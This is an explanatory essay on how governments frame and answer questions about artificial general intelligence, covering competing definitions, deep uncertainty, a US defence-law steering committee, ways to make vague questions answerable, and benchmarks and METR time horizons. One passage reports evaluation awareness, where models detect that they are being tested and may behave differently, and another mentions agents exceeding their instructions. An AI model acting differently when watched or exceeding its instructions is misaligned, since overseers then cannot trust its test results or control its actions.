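# What governments ask about artificial general intelligence, and the evidence needed to answer

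## AGI, deep uncertainty and the adviser's problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and research. Several AI companies say they intend to build it. Governments want to know when it might arrive, what it would bring, what harm it could do and what they should do now. They put these questions to scientific advisers, who have to answer while experts disagree about much of the subject, including what the term means.

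### Three definitions of AGI

An early definition from the field of international security appears in Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology. He described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions appear in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, set a higher bar when it asked them about the arrival of AGI in a 2026 survey. It defined AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional (someone who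 outperforms nine in ten of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| | Gubrud, 1997 | OpenAI, 2018 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good? | Equal to the human brain or better | Better than humans | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| At how much? | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs intelligence | Most economically valuable work | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
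| Does physical work count? | Yes, where operations require it | Unclear, though much valuable work is physical | No |

Suppose a system outperforms the people now paid to do bookkeeping, programming, translation and legal drafting, and such work makes up 60 per cent of what an economy pays for. The system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. It fails the Institute's if it negotiates no better than an average diplomat, because one weak occupation is enough to fail. Gubrud would have used the term for a system that could fill any post in a factory or on a military staff about as well as an ordinary employee, but that system would not qualify under OpenAI's charter because it does not outperform humans. Two advisers could therefore assess the same system accurately and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they use different definitions.

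Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. A date for "most work" should fall earlier than a date for "every occupation", and a minister who sees both dates may mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement among experts.

Other definitions use economic thresholds. METR lists $100 billion in profits and 10 per cent growth in world output among the proposals. These are easy to check, but a system would meet them only after firms had bought it, reorganised around it and earned something from it, which could take years. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with five levels, from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. The levels are probably more useful to a government than any single threshold, because it needs different policies at the lower levels than at the top.

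### The systems that already exist

Three more terms help distinguish AGI, which is hypothetical, from systems that exist. *General-purpose AI* exists, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Large language models, which learn patterns from huge quantities of text, are the most familiar kind of general-purpose AI. The definition requires only breadth, so a cheap model that writes mediocre recipes, poems and computer code qualifies, even though it is far from AGI.

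A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier last year may be free to download this year, with the same abilities it had before. A law that covers only frontier models can therefore stop applying to a dangerous model simply because a better one has come out.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. An agent differs from a chatbot largely in the software around the model. To build an agent, developers connect the model to a browser or a programming environment and let it take many steps before a person looks at the result. The same model can therefore answer questions in one product and act as an agent in another. An agent can also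 do a good deal of useful or harmful work without coming close to AGI.

At the end of 2026 such agents do a growing share of the work of building their own successors. The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes agents that write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to Inc. Russia's summary of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of their data comes from the developers' own assessments, and shortages of computing power or training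 data could slow the trend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company is improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. However, the United Nations panel found in July that systems still fell short in reliability, in long multi-step projects and in dealing with the physical world, and RAND's *Infinite Potential* still describes AGI as hypothetical.

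### Is AGI the wrong thing to make policy about?

Some researchers think that governments should stop using the term AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued that it distorts policy before any debate begins, drawing on a paper he co-wrote, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. He objected partly to the term's shifting definition. In a conversation he examined between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, formerly the White House adviser on AI, AGI went from doing anything a person can do at a computer, only better, to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and eventually to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarked that the last description could fit a calculator. Without a fixed definition, a company can present almost any new product as a step towards AGI.

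Salvaggio also objects to how the goal of AGI affects decisions made today. A government that expects AGI to solve climate change has a reason to put off hard decisions about energy, and it will still face those decisions if AGI never arrives. Treating AGI as a technical target also hides political questions about whose problems the technology should solve. Labour unions, for instance, have had little say in a project that aims to transform labour. Salvaggio wants policymakers to name specific problems and support tools designed to solve them.

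He supported the case with a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure does not fully support the title of his article. A researcher can believe that scale alone will fail and still expect a new method to succeed soon, and the survey predates the events of 2026 described above. In the same survey, 77 per cent preferred to give priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. This result supports his case better because it does not depend on when AGI might arrive.

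RAND takes a different view, recommending that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance. Between April 2025 and May 2026, its researchers ran 26 tabletop games, typically with ten to sixteen former officials, business leaders and policy experts, who had two hours to respond to an imagined crisis caused by advanced AI. Because each game started from a crisis, the results are not evidence that one is coming, but they show where experienced people expect existing tools to fail. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond.

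The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Salvaggio criticises treating AGI as a *goal* for a state to fund and hurry towards, while RAND treats it as a *contingency*, like a flood or a bank run. His arguments are strong against a research or industrial policy organised around something nobody can define, but much weaker against preparation, especially preparation that would be useful even without AGI. Monitoring the labour market, for example, would help in any large wave of automation. The confusion over definitions remains a practical difficulty for both positions, because an emergency measure meant to start "when AGI arrives" would first prompt a dispute about whether it had arrived.

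### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers houses against fire faces ordinary risk. Suppose its records show that two houses in every thousand burn down each year and that the average claim is £150,000. The insurer expects to pay £300 per house per year and sets its premium somewhat above that. It doesn't need to know which houses will burn. The probabilities are known, the losses are measured in money, and another insurer with the same records would set about the same price.

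Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the model of how things work, on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. A couple choosing the town where they will live for the next forty years faces this problem. A new railway line might bring employers to the town, or it might draw shops and young people away to the nearest city, and economists could defend either account. Because they do not agree on how towns prosper, they cannot agree on the probability that this one will. If one partner wants quiet and the other wants opportunity, even a perfect forecast would not settle the couple's disagreement.

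Much of the debate about advanced AI takes place under deep uncertainty. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that some experts thought the worst risks, such as large-scale unemployment or humanity losing control over AI systems, were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years. They also interpreted the existing evidence differently. This second disagreement is harder for an adviser to deal with, because people who interpret the same results through different models may still disagree when more results come in. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

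The uncertainty is deeper for some questions than for others, and an adviser who calls the whole subject unknowable is as unhelpful as one who offers a single confident date. Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A ministry dealing with AI-assisted fraud can use counts and costs, much as the insurer does, even if a ministry planning for AGI cannot.

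### The evidence dilemma

More research would reduce some of this uncertainty, but the technology changes while the research is being done. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The United Nations panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, focused almost entirely on the risk of acting too late. It said that governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but may have lost the chance to make them by the time the evidence arrives.

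The danger of acting early deserves more attention than it gets in the panel's wording. For example, an early rule might have covered only models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The rule would therefore have missed a growing part of the progress it was meant to catch, and by then companies and regulators would have built their routines around it.

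The scientific reports lag too. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. The United Nations panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, known as the time horizon, doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held, the length would have grown between three and seven times in the eleven months after the cut-off, while officials were still treating the February report as current.

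Some of the evidence is also hard to get and hard to trust. Developers hold most of the test results and choose what to share with governments. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. The panel nevertheless called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and pointed to more realistic tests, monitoring after release and incident reporting. These measures shorten the wait for evidence but don't remove it, so governments still have to argue about when they know enough to act.

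### What the adviser does and what the politician decides

A science adviser reports what the evidence supports, how strongly, and where experts disagree, then sets out the options and their likely consequences. Elected officials choose among them, because the choice depends on value judgments that experiments cannot settle. The United Nations panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations.

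Mandatory testing before release, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for, illustrates the division between an adviser's job and a minister's. An adviser can report what present tests detect and miss, estimate how long they would delay a new model, and compare a legal duty to test with a voluntary scheme or no scheme. She can also say which of these would look wise if progress stalls and which if it speeds up. But a minister, who answers to voters, has to decide how many months of delay to a useful medical tool the country should accept for a smaller chance of a serious accident. Waiting for better evidence also belongs on the list of options, with its drawbacks stated like those of the others.

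In late November 2026, expert advice on AI became the basis for a political proposal in Britain. The directors of the AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read that caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee, told it that the world was at a tipping point, and proposed an agreement among the G20 countries. The judgement about capabilities came from the institute, but Burnham decided to devote Britain's G20 presidency to it. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.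 The United States gives its counterpart to the British institute about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The two leaders disagree partly about values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of national advantage, and partly about facts, such as how far ahead American companies are and whether present safety methods will work on stronger systems. An adviser to either leader can help by separating the two kinds of disagreement, so that the leader does not mistake one for the other.

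In practice the separation is never complete. Someone has to decide which dangers to measure first and how much evidence justifies a warning, and both decisions reflect a view of what matters. The British institute also plans to publish draft voluntary standards for the industry, which goes somewhat beyond reporting evidence. Advisers cannot avoid such choices, but they can state them openly so that ministers can see where they would have chosen differently.

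## Collecting the questions and making them answerable

In December 2025 the United States Congress wrote a list of questions about AGI into law. The list is in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, and the Pentagon has until 31 January 2027 to report its answers. Congress drafted the list with some care, but most questions that politicians ask advisers are much vaguer, and someone has to reword them before evidence can help answer them.

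### Section 1535, clause by clause

The law told the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the American military, chair it together. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the committee must:

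1. write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for limiting their risks, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
2. analyse where AI is heading over several periods and which technologies could lead to AGI, among them AI agents, brain-inspired chips, ideas from cognitive science and the infrastructure for running AI at large scale;
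3. assess how rivals' technology, operations and military doctrine may develop as they use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
4. analyse what would happen to military operations, and to the work of commanders, if the Pentagon connected advanced AI to its networks;
5. write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with ethical and technical limits, ways for people to override it, estimates of the money and staff required, and measurable goals;
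6. analyse the threats from rivals' use of advanced AI, and develop defences.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report may have a secret annex, but the deputy secretary has to publish the rest. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The duties to study trajectories, rivals and threats require facts and forecasts, but the strategy also requires value judgements. Congress asked for limits that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical". No experiment can show how much human control is appropriate in a war, or how much to give up for speed. Congress left that judgement to a committee of unelected officers and officials.

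The law defines artificial intelligence, by reference to an act for 2019, but does not define AGI. The committee therefore has to choose a definition, and could settle whether any system "approaches" AGI by choosing a strict or a loose one. Congress partly avoided the problem by extending the policy to every system "more advanced than any existing" one, but it is unclear what date "existing" refers to. If it refers to December 2025, models that companies released during 2026 already qualify. If it refers to the day on which someone reads the policy, no system that the Pentagon could buy will qualify, because any such system would already exist.

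### The earlier bill with AGI in its title

Five months before the law passed, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee with nearly the same members and the same deadlines. The committee still had that name in a draft defence bill summarised in the law firm Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The name no longer included AGI when negotiators for the two chambers published their compromise, although DefenseScoop still used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

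The questions changed along with the name. Rounds's bill called for a study of technologies that "would support achievement" of AGI, and of rivals' progress "towards the goal of achieving" it. Anyone who follows that wording has to assume that the United States and its rivals are pursuing AGI. The final law covers technologies that "could enable" AGI and rivals' uses of AI in general, "including any pursuit" of AGI, so the committee can still give a useful answer if a rival is pursuing something else, as China may be. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a forum in the US Capitol, records the view that AGI plays a more limited role in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley, and that Beijing puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries.

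Rounds also wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, with loans and purchase commitments to help pay for it. Congress dropped the financing, made the adoption "risk-informed" and added the requirement to study how people could override the systems. These changes improved the questions, but Congress also dropped Rounds's definition of AGI, which covered systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" would have caused arguments, but the committee would at least have had a written definition to start from.

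### Does the committee exist?

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA* that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The law did not require the Pentagon to announce either. On 7 April, six days after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the committee only as something the law directs the secretary to create.

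The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who is a member of the committee by law, gave written evidence to a House subcommittee on 14 May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) described AI tools that had helped American forces strike some 13,000 targets, but did not mention the committee or AGI. The hearing was about current programmes, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee did not exist, but it does suggest that the committee was not a high priority for him.

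Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, so it would have had few resources even if it had started on time. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before the report was due. They warned that its busy members might pass the work to subordinates, who would meet Congress's requirements but postpone the difficult disagreements. They thought the eleven months between the report and the committee's expiry could matter more than the report itself, if members of Congress kept asking about the committee's work.

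### Questions from senators, a forum and other governments

On 3 March 2026, before the committee was due to exist, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent the secretary of defence a letter suggesting six areas for it to cover: China's progress, Chinese thinking about advanced AI, the chance that AI systems will rapidly improve AI itself, the security practices of Chinese developers, ways to sabotage American AI, and methods of detecting secret AI projects. He also asked for a briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter.

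Some of Banks's questions are close to answerable as they stand. He asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI, in model performance and in the total computing power used for training, and what further information would make it more precise. He also asked which signs, such as power use, cooling or chip shipments, might reveal a hidden data centre. An analyst can measure these things or explain why she can't. It is harder to say whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side "an enduring AI lead", partly because nobody has said how many months or years count as enduring.

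About 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended the Capitol forum on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and helped to pay for the event, so the agenda probably favoured questions about risk. The participants discussed how policymakers should understand advanced AI, what warning signs might precede more general and autonomous systems, and which government actions would be useful whatever happened. In other sessions, they discussed whether the United States needs a "grand strategy" for AGI, and whether it is in a race with China and, if so, what kind.

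In a briefing paper for the participants, Oliver Stephenson of the federation repeated five questions from RAND. Could AGI make "wonder weapons" possible? Could it shift power between states? Could it give non-experts the means to develop weapons of mass destruction? Could artificial entities become actors that threaten global security? Could AGI destabilise the international system? These questions help a government check that it has not forgotten a whole category of danger, but they are less useful for choosing a policy, because "could" is such a low standard that the answer to all five is probably yes.

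Stephenson's own question was more practical. He wanted policymakers to ask which future any proposed strategy assumes, and how well it would work if that assumption were wrong. In his examples, a government that expects AGI soon may want something like nuclear policy, managing a race with rivals and trying to prevent misuse. A government that expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, may concentrate on regulating particular industries and retraining workers. Some measures essential in the first case would be unnecessary or even harmful in the second.

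Politicians' questions are less orderly in conversation. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) described an April meeting between members of a House subcommittee and AI executives and academics. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, and William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to make pornographic images with someone's likeness. An adviser would need a different kind of evidence for each question, and Timmons's is mainly about what the law should forbid.

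In October 2026 a new US presidential task force decided to commission a report from the President's science advisers on risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

A government's policies also show what it needs to know, even when it has not written the question down. Britain's G20 proposal depends on whether AI is outpacing people's ability to control it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China's "AI Plus" strategy aims for 90 per cent adoption of AI across the economy by 2030. Whether or not AGI ever arrives, Chinese officials therefore need to know what stops firms from using existing AI.

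### The questions and the decisions behind them

Few of the people who asked these questions said which decision they had in mind, so the decisions in the table are inferences. An adviser should check them with whoever asked.

| Question | Who asked | What decision hangs on it | What evidence could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which technologies could lead to AGI, and over what period? | US Congress, section 1535 | How much to plan and spend now for much stronger systems | Trends in test results, forecasts, expert judgement |
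| Can people override AI in military operations? | US Congress, section 1535 | Which tasks commanders may hand over to AI | Exercises in which the AI fails or misleads its operators |
| How large is the gap between American and Chinese AI? | Senator Banks | Whether to change export controls or the pace of military adoption | The same tests on both countries' models, estimates of computing power |
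| Would we notice a secret AI project? | Senator Banks | What intelligence agencies should watch | Trials of detection methods on data centres whose location is known |
| Could AI-driven research give one side an enduring lead? | Senator Banks | Whether to speed up, or to seek an agreement with rivals | Measurements of how much AI speeds up research, models of future progress |
| Might non-experts gain the means to make weapons of mass destruction? | RAND, repeated at the Capitol forum | Whether to restrict certain models or laboratory supplies | Experiments on people with and without AI help, records of attempted misuse |
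| What would warn us of more general and autonomous AI? | Capitol forum | When to start an emergency plan | Changes in a few abilities that officials have chosen in advance |
| Is AI advancing faster than our ability to control it? | British government, by inference | Whether to seek an international agreement | Results of capability tests and safety tests over the same years |
| How can a district attract AI firms? | Representative Burlison | Whether to offer tax relief, land or power | Results of earlier incentives in similar districts |
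| What stops firms from using AI? | Chinese government, by inference | Where to spend on training and subsidies | Surveys of firms, comparisons of similar firms |
| Should AI pornography with a real person's likeness be illegal? | Representative Timmons | Whether to create a criminal offence | Counts of cases and studies of victims, for the factual part only |

Most of the questions on the list are about defence and security because so many of them came from an American defence law. A health ministry would want to know which AI diagnoses it can rely on, and an education ministry would want to know what to teach children who will start work in 2040.

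### How to rewrite a vague question

An adviser can turn most vague questions into answerable ones in four steps.

1. Name the decision. Ask the minister what she would do if the answer were yes, and what she would do if it were no. If she would do the same thing, the answer may still be interesting, but she doesn't need it.
2. Fix the definition and the date. Replace "AGI" with the ability that matters for the decision. Participants at the Capitol forum suggested abilities such as automating much of research and development, or working for long periods without supervision. The date should come from the decision as well. A power station takes years to build, so a minister who is considering one needs a longer forecast than a minister who is considering a software contract.
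3. Choose something observable. Two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree afterwards on whether it happened.
4. Split fact from value, and leave the value judgement to the minister.

The adviser often has to return to an earlier step. For example, while looking for something to observe, the adviser may find that the definition is still too loose.

### "Is AGI dangerous?"

Suppose a health minister asks this in early 2027. In conversation, she explains that she has to decide by the summer whether to support a law requiring independent safety tests before a company releases a new frontier model. Her main worry is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law would take a year to come into force, and parliament would review it two years later, so she needs an answer that covers the period to mid-2030.

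The question no longer needs to mention AGI. The law would apply to frontier models whatever anyone calls them, and a model that falls well short of AGI might still be good at teaching people laboratory work.

Biological attacks are hard to use as evidence, because they are rare and the law is meant to prevent them. A better method is an experiment that researchers call an uplift study. Biosecurity specialists could choose a harmless laboratory task that needs many of the skills an attack would require, then give it to two groups of beginners, one with the AI model and the other with only a search engine. The minister's question then becomes "By July 2030, will any publicly available model raise beginners' success rate on this task by at least 20 percentage points?"

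The threshold needs some thought, because "twice as many successes" covers both a rise from 1 beginner in 100 to 2 and a rise from 30 to 60, which adds thirty times as many successful beginners. The experiment is also only a stand-in for making a weapon, since a person who can grow harmless bacteria may still fail to make one. An adviser has to state this limitation along with the answer.

Before she sees the forecast, the minister should decide how much added danger would justify the tests. Suppose she would support compulsory tests if the chance is above 10 per cent. If the experts' estimates run from 20 to 40 per cent, she can act even though the highest is twice the lowest. If they run from 5 to 30 per cent, they fall on both sides of her threshold, so she has a harder decision and a reason to pay for more research.

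Other decisions require different questions. An official deciding whether AI agents may change her department's records without human approval should ask how often the agents exceed their instructions during a six-month trial on a copy of the system, and how long staff take to notice. These questions are also about danger, but she could not answer them with the results of the biological experiment.

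Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an online survey compiled by the futurist David Wood, asks for the probability that an incident involving AI will have rapidly killed at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. This is far better than "Is AGI dangerous?", because it has a definition, a time limit and an outcome. But the ten years start when AGI is created, so people who dispute whether AGI exists will also dispute when the time runs out. A "no" covers everything from perfect safety to 900 million deaths. Respondents also disagreed about what "involving AI" meant. One expected most of the deaths to come from wars and upheaval after economic disruption, while another excluded conflicts provoked by AI-made misinformation, reasoning that people are responsible for what they believe. And since the survey aimed to improve public debate, no particular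 decision depended on the number.

For questions about dates, one respondent suggested asking when AGI will be 20 per cent likely and 80 per cent likely, as well as 50. The gap between those dates shows how unsure the forecaster is.

### "Will AGI help our economy?"

A finance minister may ask this to learn whether to count on extra tax revenue in his budget for 2028 to 2032. The label AGI is again unnecessary, because taxpayers' earnings depend on what firms do with AI. "Help" and "our" need clearer definitions, because an economy can produce more while wages stand still, and part of the gain may go abroad if a country rents its AI from foreign companies.

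A suitable question for the budget is "Will output per hour worked, as the national statistics office measures it, grow by more than 1.5 per cent a year on average from 2028 to 2032?" Suppose the existing forecast is 1 per cent and the economy produces £1 trillion in 2027. If hours worked stay the same, five years of growth at 1 per cent would raise output to about £1.051 trillion, and growth at 1.5 per cent would raise it to about £1.077 trillion. If taxes take 35 per cent of output, the faster growth would bring in roughly £9 billion more revenue in the final year.

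Answering this question wouldn't show whether AI caused the growth. That hardly matters for the budget, because the growth brings in tax whatever its cause. But if the minister were deciding whether to subsidise AI, he would need to know the cause, and national growth figures can't establish it. He would need to compare firms that received help with similar firms that did not, over the same years. Burlison's question about attracting AI firms to a district also needs this kind of comparison, with the benefits weighed against the cost of the incentives.

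The value judgement concerns who gains. An adviser can estimate the likely effects on a typical worker's pay, jobs in translation or accounting, and company profits. The minister has to judge whether £9 billion in revenue makes up for the loss of several thousand careers, and defend that judgement to the people affected.

The indicators that are easiest to count may not measure the outcome a government cares about. China's target of 90 per cent adoption is simple to check once officials have defined adoption, but a firm can adopt AI and gain nothing from it. A commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national AI scorecard with indicators in six areas, including talent, energy and supply chains. The scorecard could supply useful data, but it is meant to assess American competitiveness, and a country can become more competitive without most of its workers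 becoming better off.

### Questions that still go wrong

Some questions are precise but not tied to a particular decision. In 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal called the time left until AGI "the 64 billion dollar question", according to an opinion article in TIME. The same article called for government access to information about the most powerful systems and for security rules to prevent their theft, and argued that both would be sensible even if AGI were impossible. If that is right, a government can adopt both measures without knowing the date. It needs the date for other decisions, such as how soon to have an emergency fund ready for people who lose their jobs.

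The report that the White House task force plans to commission runs a similar risk. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, NDTV reported, but it agreed to develop a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The science advisers would do well to ask early whether their findings will shape that system or some other decision.

Hidden value judgements are harder to notice because they tend to look like facts. Basumallik and colleagues quote the claim, from a January 2026 Pentagon strategy memo, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The claim depends on at least three matters of fact: how much time further testing would take, what a rival could do with that time, and how often untested systems would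 go wrong. It also depends on a judgement about how many accidents, perhaps fatal ones, are acceptable for the sake of speed. A general and a soldier's family could agree on all the facts and still disagree about that judgement. The memo may well be right, but an adviser who presents its claim as a finding is making a political choice without disclosing it.

In a milder case, Stanley's evidence described the use of AI in the war with Iran and said the question was no longer whether it works but how to extend it to three million users. Whether it works depends on what it is for. He reported the speed and number of strikes in detail, but those figures cannot show how many of the targets were the right ones.

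A definition can also decide the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon and defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. AGI in that sense could be dangerous by definition, because the definition includes dangerous abilities. Harrigan had a good reason for this wording, since he wanted defence officials to concentrate on the abilities that matter most for national security. But it would be a mistake to apply a forecast for a milder kind of AGI, such as one that can do most office work, to AGI as he defined it.

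The same can happen with benefits. If a government adopts 10 per cent growth in world output as its threshold for AGI, then AGI helps the world economy by definition, and a study confirming this would add no information.

The most extreme example is President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and the President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The order's text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, presents the change as a recognition of what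 the newest systems can do, but researchers reserve the term "superintelligence" for something far more capable. An American official who is asked when superintelligence will arrive can now correctly reply that the government has used it for years. A foreign adviser who reads that reply without also reading the order could badly misjudge what the United States has built.

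## Answering "How close is AGI, and how fast is it coming?"

Researchers can measure how well AI systems do particular tasks and how fast the results improve, but no test measures how far away AGI is. An adviser can therefore replace the minister's question with one that has an observable answer, such as "When will an AI system complete software projects that take a skilled person a month?"

### Benchmarks and how quickly models exhaust them

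A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, tests whether AI agents can repair real faults in open-source software. The top score rose from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent in the year to January 2025, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*.

Scores on other tests also rose. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, listed the gains since the start of that year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, and on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 75 to 85 per cent. Newer models have since scored higher on these tests.

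A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which model is better. Researchers then write a harder test, which saturates in turn. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argued that this leaves policymakers without a stable list of things AI can't do. He noted that benchmarks used to compare specialised systems with ordinary people, and now compare general-purpose systems with experts. He doubted that this change was only an artefact of measurement, because practical uses of AI grew over the same years.

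Benchmark saturation is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because benchmarks only cover work that someone has managed to write down and mark. A model could pass every benchmark and still fail at work that nobody has turned into a test.

### Capability indices

A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch fits a statistical model to all the scores to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is, much as an exam board compares pupils who sat different papers. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the index can run for years.

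Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts the rise since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A minister can't do much with either figure, because a point doesn't correspond to anything she could observe.

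An index also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the leading models were more or less tied at 62 in late November 2026 on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis. But he found that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems and then struggle to work out what its user wanted.

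### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them.

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

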